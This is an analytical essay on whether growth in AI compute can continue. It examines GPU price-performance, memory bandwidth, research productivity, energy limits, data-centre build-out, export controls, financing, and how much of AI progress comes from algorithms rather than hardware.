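Nvidia itself advertises a much faster trend, sometimes called Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2024 it reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise this comparison because it mixes different kinds of arithmetic. Their account of the hardware makes it possible to take the figure apart:

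- The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles speed, so this accounts for a factor of 4.
- The B200 figure also assumes that at least two of every four numbers are zero, which lets the chip skip half the work. This accounts for a factor of 2.
- The remaining factor is about 130, and it includes the introduction of matrix units and the use of more than one piece of silicon in a single GPU.

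Lower precision will soon run out as a source of gains. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. Each step also reduces accuracy, and converting a model to fewer bits takes extra work.

Matrix units were also a large step. An ordinary GPU core completes one multiply-add per clock cycle, while one of Nvidia's first matrix units, introduced in 2017, completed 64. Nvidia has since made room for more matrix arithmetic by cutting back on 64-bit units, which scientific programs need but AI mostly doesn't, though its 2025 chip, the B300, has few of them left to remove.

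Chips can't keep getting bigger either. Manufacturing machines can print only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's largest chips are already close to that limit. Since 2024, Nvidia has joined several pieces of silicon into one GPU. This makes each GPU faster, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon, so speed per dollar improves much less.

16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year, or about 6,100-fold over 18 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit 16-bit hardware and matrix units with roughly a factor of 10. By a rough calculation, without that factor speed would have grown 610-fold, doubling about every two years, and speed per dollar would have doubled only about every 3.2 years. At that rate, training compute on a fixed budget would grow 1.24-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold.

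Progress in 16-bit speed already appears slower. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B300 does 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, which implies about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, so speed has doubled about every 2.5 years rather than every 1.43. Two chips are too few to establish a new trend, and Nvidia has concentrated on 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, but developers benefit from that speed only as far as their models tolerate such low precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates.

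### Slow memory

A fast chip is useful only if data reach it quickly enough. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The number of 16-bit operations a GPU can do for each byte it reads rose by 32.5 percent a year, or roughly 160-fold over 18 years. A program that does fewer operations per byte than the chip can leaves part of the chip idle.

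Suppose that a program spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for memory. After ten years at the measured rates, arithmetic is 127 times as fast and memory 7.7 times as fast. The program then takes

0.5 ÷ 127 + 0.5 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 0.069

of its original time, so it runs only about 14 times as fast. Almost all of the remaining time goes on memory.

Limited memory bandwidth slows training less than many other tasks, because multiplying large matrices involves many operations for every number read. But it can severely slow running a language model. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight it uses from memory, and it does only about two operations with each. Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces many tokens, but the speed of a single long chain of reasoning still depends on bandwidth.

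Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory in 2016. In its first year, this memory gave more than twice the bandwidth of the previous generation's best chips, and its bandwidth has since grown by about 27 percent a year. But it is expensive, and across all the GPUs, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8 percent a year, or a doubling every nine years. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect a shortage of memory chips to widen the gap further. Using fewer bits per number helps with bandwidth as well as arithmetic, since each byte then holds more numbers, but this gain also has a definite end.

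### Each doubling takes more researchers

Even where physics allows further progress, it costs more than it used to. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If each researcher had continued to contribute as much as before, a constant number could have sustained this exponential growth. They estimated that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

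At that rate, research productivity falls 18-fold in a little over 40 years, or about 21 doublings of density. Each doubling therefore took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers stopped growing and this pattern continued, after a doubling that took two years, the next would take 2.3 years and the one after that 2.6. Ten doublings would take about 40 years instead of 20.

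The finding is about effort per doubling, so it doesn't imply that progress must stop. The industry kept to its schedule for decades because growing sales paid for more researchers, and the AI boom now provides a great deal of money for chip research. But chip progress therefore partly depends on the same spending boom that drives the growth in training compute. If AI budgets level off around 2030, money for chip research may level off soon afterwards, and price-performance would then improve more slowly just when developers most need it to improve. The worked examples above are somewhat optimistic because they keep chips improving at the same rate after budgets stop growing.

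Density is also a narrow measure of what chip researchers produce. Matrix units made AI chips faster without making transistors denser, so the difficulty of AI chip research as a whole may have grown less than the 18-fold figure suggests. But those gains came from a new line of research, which could also get harder once researchers have found the easiest improvements.

### The energy floor

Physics sets a lower limit on the energy that a calculation takes. Ho and colleagues estimated this limit for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all present chips. Their starting point was Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least

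k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A real transistor needs more energy than the Landauer minimum, because at that level thermal noise would constantly flip bits. Making a switch reliable takes 10 to 100 times the minimum. A single 4-bit operation also involves many switches. Ho and colleagues assumed a range of 30 to 3,000, because a bare multiplier needs few switches but a working chip also needs circuits to control it.

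The wires between transistors use energy too. The energy to charge them in one operation is

capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage².

The capacitance per metre of wire has hardly changed in 15 years. Shorter wires and lower voltage both reduce the energy used per operation, but below about 0.1 volts transistors would switch too unreliably to be worth using. With middle values for every quantity, the wires and the transistors each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

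Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the limit is about 207 times higher. The estimate could easily be five times too high or too low.

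A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs at 32 bits, which would bring chips to the limit around 2043. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.57 years for the 16-bit efficiency of each year's fastest GPU, which would bring chips to the limit around 2034. That faster rate includes the gains from matrix units and lower precision. Between the H100 and the B300, 16-bit operations per joule rose only about 1.45-fold in three years, and at that pace the limit is several decades away. At all three rates, chips would reach the limit some years after budgets are likely to level off, so the energy limit is unlikely to end the present boom.

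The limit on chips' energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour took about $3,000 of electricity. If chips were free, computation at the H100's efficiency would be only about 11 times cheaper. If they also reached the efficiency limit, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper at 16 bits. That is about 11 doublings, or 22 years at one doubling every two years. Chips will still cost money, so the achievable gain is smaller. Further progress in price-performance would then require cheaper electricity, lower precision or a different kind of hardware.

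Landauer's limit is much further away. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) summarises an October 2026 analysis that puts the energy use of present chips a little under six orders of magnitude above the limit, which leaves room for up to about 20 doublings of efficiency. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy instead of releasing it as heat, could in principle go below it. Ho and colleagues left these circuits out because they would require a major redesign of present chips. Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for better computers, but nobody yet knows how to manufacture a competitive computer that comes close to these limits.

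### Faster software and leaner designs

Koomey also points to improvements that don't depend on smaller transistors, drawing on *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), in which Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that future gains would have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. In their best-known example, a simple Python program took about seven hours to multiply two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Rewriting it in a faster language and using all the processor's cores and its instructions for parallel arithmetic cut the time to less than half a second on the same machine, making it more than 60,000 times faster.

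Little of that gain is left for AI training, because Nvidia and others have already spent years optimising matrix multiplication for neural networks. If a training run already reaches 40 percent of its chips' peak speed, keeping the chips busier can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Larger gains require getting the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters already count those gains as algorithmic efficiency, so adding them to hardware progress would count them twice. The ordinary programs that AI agents run while they work, such as software tests, probably have more room for improvement, because few people have optimised them as thoroughly.

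Better chip design could also bring some improvement. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. They assume that at least a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, which still leaves about ten times as many transistors as the multiplication requires. A more specialised chip could remove some of this overhead, but it would run fewer kinds of programs and would still need transistors to control its calculations and move data. A tenfold gain would equal just over three doublings.

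### Failed predictions of the end

People have long predicted the end of Moore's law. Penn Engineering's *Is Moore's Law Really Dead?* notes that fears about physical limits have accompanied efforts to shrink transistors for much of their history. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had declared Moore's law finished by late 2021 and still says so, according to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, while Nvidia's chips have become several times faster. He has a commercial reason to say so, because Nvidia sells chips whose advantage comes from design.

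One of the more careful predictions, made in the industry's roadmap in the early 2000s, was that leakage from switched-off transistors would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Leakage had risen from about 0.01 percent of the power used for switching to about 10 percent as transistors shrank tenfold. Instead, manufacturers adopted a new shape of transistor, the FinFET, which leaks far less. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of the older type would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's 700-watt rating, while a good FinFET design would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

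The forecasters correctly identified a serious problem, but they wrongly assumed that manufacturers would keep using the same kind of transistor. The upper limits in today's forecasts could fail in the same way, because Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to CMOS and the roadmap's gate pitch has little bearing on stacked transistors.

But some predicted limits were real. Dennard scaling ended, and the doubling of transistor counts slowed to once every two years, as Moore had forecast in 1975. The industry kept improving computing by shifting its focus, first from clock rates to parallel cores and then from general-purpose processors to AI chips.

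The failed predictions are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year in which chips will stop improving, but much weaker evidence that chips will keep improving at the same rate. Growth in transistor counts has already slowed, each doubling of density has taken more research than the last, and several of the past gains in AI chips can't be repeated. To keep price-performance doubling every two years through the 2030s, engineers would need to find new gains of similar size about as often as they have since 2007.

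## 2022–2026: The race to build AI hardware and what could stop it

Even if chips improve more slowly, companies can get more computing power by spending more on them. Their spending has risen enormously since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). How long this can continue depends on why companies and governments want so many chips, and on which of power, manufacturing capacity, data and money runs short first.

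### Why companies and governments compete for chips

Scaling laws make very large purchases easier to justify, because a developer can show investors a forecast of a model's loss before anyone builds the data centre. According to *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, performance on practical tasks also tends to keep improving predictably once it starts to improve with scale. Competitors can make the same calculation, so each company has reason to expect the others to buy too.

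Companies also don't have enough chips to serve their existing customers. Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, but a customer who uses a language model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes how providers cope by limiting use on monthly plans and sending easy questions to smaller models. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent that year. More chips would bring these companies more revenue now as well as better models later.

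Companies also fear falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had criticised unnamed rivals for taking too much risk with their spending on compute. Demand for Anthropic's models then grew so fast that the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. OpenAI, meanwhile, presented its larger supply of compute to investors as an advantage, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Buying too much compute is also risky, because companies must pay for it even if customers don't come. A large data centre can take almost two years to build, so companies have to decide how much compute to buy long before they know what demand will be.

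Governments compete over chips because the supply determines how much AI their companies can train and run. The United States has therefore made chip exports a central part of its AI policy towards China.

### How large the build-up is

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million in 2026.

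According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips reach customers in large numbers.

The largest data centres now need as much power as a city. San Diego, for example, uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. On 27 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which belongs to xAI's parent company SpaceX, from 946 to 1,246 MW. That puts it ahead of Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. The order is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives only an 80 percent chance that an estimate is within a factor of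 1.4 of the true value.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that performance doubled every nine months in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, while hardware cost and electrical power doubled every year. Growth among the largest sites has since been slightly faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months.

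A typical data centre of one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, and that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

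The leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the compute in operation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The share was probably still under half with Google's and Meta's AI labs included. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and ads on social media.

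OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the industry by taking over chips that others would have used, but only for a few years. Suppose that they used 20 percent of the total at the end of 2025, that their compute grows fourfold a year and that the world's grows 2.5-fold. Three years later, their share would be

20% × (4 ÷ 2.5)³ ≈ 82%.

In its illustration, Epoch AI assumes that the world's total compute triples each year. These companies would then hold about 80 percent of it within five years, and after that their compute could grow only about as fast as the total.

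### Export controls and China's response

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of the AI compute sold since then has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

China has responded by building its own industry, led by Huawei, but the controls hold it back. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to remain about half as dense as those in Nvidia's chips until at least 2030. The controls also leave Huawei with little access to high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese suppliers are only beginning to produce in quantity.

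| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average computing power per chip (H100-equivalents) | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total computing power (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

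Memory is the tighter limit for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, but Epoch AI expects this gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power if it used only Chinese memory. Huawei has exceeded that share in 2026 by using stockpiled and smuggled memory, and by making one version of the Ascend 950 with slower, more readily available memory. That version processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic.

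Huawei also links more chips together, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in Nvidia's. This compensates for weak chips but uses more electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

Imports could change the balance of computing power much faster than Chinese production could. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes loosening the controls on Nvidia's H200, estimates that three million of these chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

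The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chip production. Epoch AI describes openly available models from companies such as China's DeepSeek as not too far behind the leaders in quality. Export controls have slowed the growth of China's compute far more clearly than they have slowed its AI research.

### Four physical limits

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer can obtain about 10 to 40 percent of the available chips, or of the power available across many sites.

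| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip production. It left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

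Hardware already in operation supports this conclusion. Colossus 2 has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, each able to do 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If its owner used the whole site for one run of nine months, or 23.7 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation, the run would take

1.475 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 23.7 million ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That is more than 50 times the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known. Meta plans to have 5.24 million H100-equivalents at its Hyperion site in 2028, enough for about 10²⁹ FLOP on the same assumptions. Two sites of that size could complete the run Epoch AI considered. The assumptions are generous, since developers need most of their chips for customers and experiments. But the estimates suggest that the size of the largest known run reflects developers' choices more than a lack of hardware.

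### Power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its 16,000 H100s each needed up to 1,700 watts, counting cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but its power needs would grow much less:

- More efficient chips would do about 4 times as much work per watt.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would save another factor of 2.
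- Running for about 3 times as long would spread the work out and reduce the power needed at any moment.

Together these changes save a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama 3.1's power, or roughly 6 GW.

To judge whether one developer could get that much, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have about 90 GW of capacity by 2030, including 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80 percent of its share for one training run, the run would get about 8 GW.

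Companies have since secured power much faster than this projection implied. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If OpenAI meets that forecast, it will have as much power as Epoch AI estimated the best-supplied company would have in 2030, about three years early. Some of this capacity is outside the United States, and the forecast capacity may not all be built, but power has so far limited growth less than Epoch AI expected.

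Each megawatt also supports more computing than before. Google's site at Fort Wayne, which Epoch AI listed as newly operational on 1 December 2026, has 383,000 H100-equivalents on 173 MW. That is about 2,200 per megawatt, nearly twice as many as at Colossus 2.

Finding enough power at a single site is harder. If the record kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would have over 4 GW by mid-2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, is due to have about 2.3 GW by then. Cooling and other overheads would bring Fairwater's total to roughly 3 GW, which is within the 2024 study's range for one site but only half of what the run would need. Epoch AI counts a project only after construction has started, so larger ones may still appear. If none do, developers will have to spread their biggest runs over several sites. The 2024 study found that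 data links between sites could probably support this.

Developers can also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimated that gas or solar plants could supply much more power within three to five years of a decision to build. It expected the power infrastructure for a large training run to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too, but may have to wait for it.

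### Chips and memory

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to limit chip production more than silicon itself. Both did limit production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By May 2026, high-bandwidth memory made up 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52 percent in early 2024.

Production has nevertheless kept up with the study's forecast. Its central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for the largest training run. *AI in 2030* projects that installed computing power will grow 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025 would grow to about 560 million by the end of 2029, and 100 million would be 18 percent of the total. A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 8-bit precision would need only about 10 million.

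Shortages of memory and packaging are therefore more likely to slow the whole industry's growth than to prevent one very large training run. They also force developers to divide scarce chips between training new models and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold.

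These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's recent chips, running a large open model, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on how much text the model had to read for each request. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The ranges overlap, so there may have been plenty of capacity for short questions but a shortage for AI agents, which read far more text. A later Epoch AI estimate is somewhat more reassuring, with capacity for agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, largely because of better chips and systems, though that is still well below tenfold.

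A shortage of this kind could slow training even when enough chips exist, because a developer that can sell every token it produces gives up revenue whenever it uses chips for training. *AI in 2030* argues that this is unlikely to slow training much, because a larger training run produces a better model to sell. It also notes that a leading training run used only about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing power. If the computing power used in leading training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and installed computing power grows 2.3-fold, that share roughly doubles every year and reaches about 40 percent after four years, around the end of the decade.

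### Data and latency

The web pages in search indexes contain about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected this to grow 50% by 2030. It thought images, audio and video might triple the usable data. After allowing for poor quality, limited access and repeated use of the same text, it estimated the usable total at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens.

The Chinchilla rule converts data into a limit on compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D ÷ 20 parameters, so

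C ≈ 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D².

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then need about 820 trillion tokens, twice the low end of Epoch AI's range. At 100 times the recommended ratio, the upper end of current practice, the same run would need ten times as many tokens, or about 8 quadrillion. That is still within the range, but the limit is tighter than the 2024 calculation suggests.

*AI in 2030* concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole will not. One way around the limit is to train reasoning models on their own successful attempts at problems, which turns computation into training data. This method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and software, so data could still run short in other fields.

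Latency is the least pressing of the four limits. In each step of training, data must pass through the network's layers in order and back again before the weights can change, and adding chips can't remove that delay. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain number this does little to improve learning. Training a larger model therefore takes more steps, one after another. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of this limit, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 15 times the size of the training run in question.

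### Money

Large technology companies paid for most of the early build-up from their ordinary profits. The five largest data-centre builders, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year's AI capital spending had risen from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion.

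Since 2023, the hyperscalers' capital spending has grown about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, has grown only 23 percent a year. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), this happened in the second quarter. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028 on its current trend.

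If both trends continued for two years after spending equaled cash flow, spending would grow from $730 billion a year to about $2.1 trillion, or about 1.9 times cash flow ((1.70 ÷ 1.23)²). The companies would then have to find roughly $1 trillion a year from savings, lenders or shareholders.

Hyperscalers have already begun to raise money. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, The Decoder reported, and Amazon has issued bonds. On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the scale and breadth of AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. The Bank expected hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

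Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is nevertheless unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors committed nearly $50 billion of debt for a build-up that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its yearly revenue rate was below $9 billion. Most of it works as follows:

- A separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders.
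- Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees up to $29 billion in case Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed loan pays 5.75 percent interest.
- Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5 percent. They are the last to be repaid if Anthropic defaults.

The rest, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

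This shows that lenders will finance a fast-growing AI company if a richer one shares the risk. But if demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom might have to pay Anthropic's lenders just as its own chip sales collapsed. Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing companies in history, so weaker borrowers may not get similar terms. According to an article in The Information, based on a panel with executives from three smaller cloud companies, the main bottleneck is capital rather than compute.

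### The argument from demand

Optimists reply that revenue will pay for the chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and then rose from a yearly rate of $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. That is more than the roughly $90 billion a year the two companies were spending on compute, although they also have salaries and other costs.

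The revenue figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share. Some of the growth may have come from a single advance, AI agents that write software well, and could slow once most programmers use them. The companies' combined revenue rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but then took about four months to double again. You and Bye point out that if revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so growth must slow before then unless AI transforms the economy.

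Whether investors get their money back depends on how soon that slowdown comes. The market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in mid-2026. If it triples every year, it will reach about $1.8 trillion in 2028, close to the $2.1 trillion that capital spending will reach that year on the current trend. If it only doubles, it will reach $800 billion, and lenders would have to trust that revenue will catch up much later. Chips and buildings last for several years, so yearly revenue need not equal yearly spending, but a gap that wide would be hard to finance for long.

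### Which limit comes first

Memory and packaging are already limiting the industry's growth, but the leading developers can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. By the estimate above, they could do so until about 2028. After that, maintaining fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending each year, even with better chips. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of American GDP. Investors are unlikely to provide that much without much faster economic growth.

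A shortage of money is therefore likely to end the fast growth before a shortage of power does, probably in 2028 or 2029. A financial crisis or a disappointing year for AI revenue could make this happen sooner, and another two years of revenue tripling could delay it. This estimate assumes much slower growth in compute than the failed forecasts of 2018 and 2022 did, but spending is now so large that a few more doublings would make it a substantial part of the economy.

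Growth in compute would then slow gradually rather than stop. If spending on AI chips stayed constant after 2028, price-performance kept doubling every two years and older chips stayed in use, the world's AI computing power would grow about 1.85-fold in 2029, 1.65-fold in 2030 and 1.56-fold in 2031, down from 2.5-fold a year. The earlier worked examples assumed that growth would drop to 1.41-fold immediately, but it would take several years to fall that far unless companies retired old chips quickly.

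## 2025–2026: How much of AI progress depends on hardware growth

If growth in compute slows around 2029, AI progress will slow as well, but estimates of how much differ widely. Slower hardware growth would limit the compute available for training and might also slow algorithmic progress, which has so far added to the gains from compute.

### How fast algorithms improve

Measuring progress over several years is difficult because the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. In response, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

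score = σ(α × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same one.

On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Scores on it predict time horizons fairly well. At 0.55 units a year, the time horizon at a 50 percent success rate doubles about every four to five months.

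Ho and colleagues also used their common scale for models from different years to estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year (0.78 orders of magnitude). Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude). By these figures, algorithms and data supplied slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute.

The table uses the same figures to show how much a slowdown in compute growth could affect AI progress. It assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of capability, and that growth in training compute eventually falls to 1.41-fold a year, the rate from chip improvements alone.

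| Case | Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Capability units gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5× | 6× | 0.55 |
| Only compute slows | 1.41× | 6× | 0.35 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 1.41× | 1.5× | 0.12 |

Progress continues at more than 60 percent of its recent pace in the second case, but at only about a fifth in the third. The pace therefore depends far more on whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute than on the exact share of past progress that came from hardware.

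The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions behind such estimates can change them by close to a factor of ten. A single number for capability also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models, for example, do better on one coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a benchmark that uses images.

Other methods give slower rates of improvement in algorithms and data. If the gains that Patel and Han measured for data and for model recipes multiply, they come to about 1.9-fold a year. But those small experiments left out unpublished methods and later stages of training, so they could easily miss much of what leading companies have gained. If the yearly gain were threefold rather than sixfold, algorithms and data would account for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute.

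### Small training runs and large compute budgets

In December 2026, Anthropic released unusually direct evidence on the role of algorithms. OpenAI had published a curve showing how its models' loss had fallen over time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the same curve for Anthropic's models there and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

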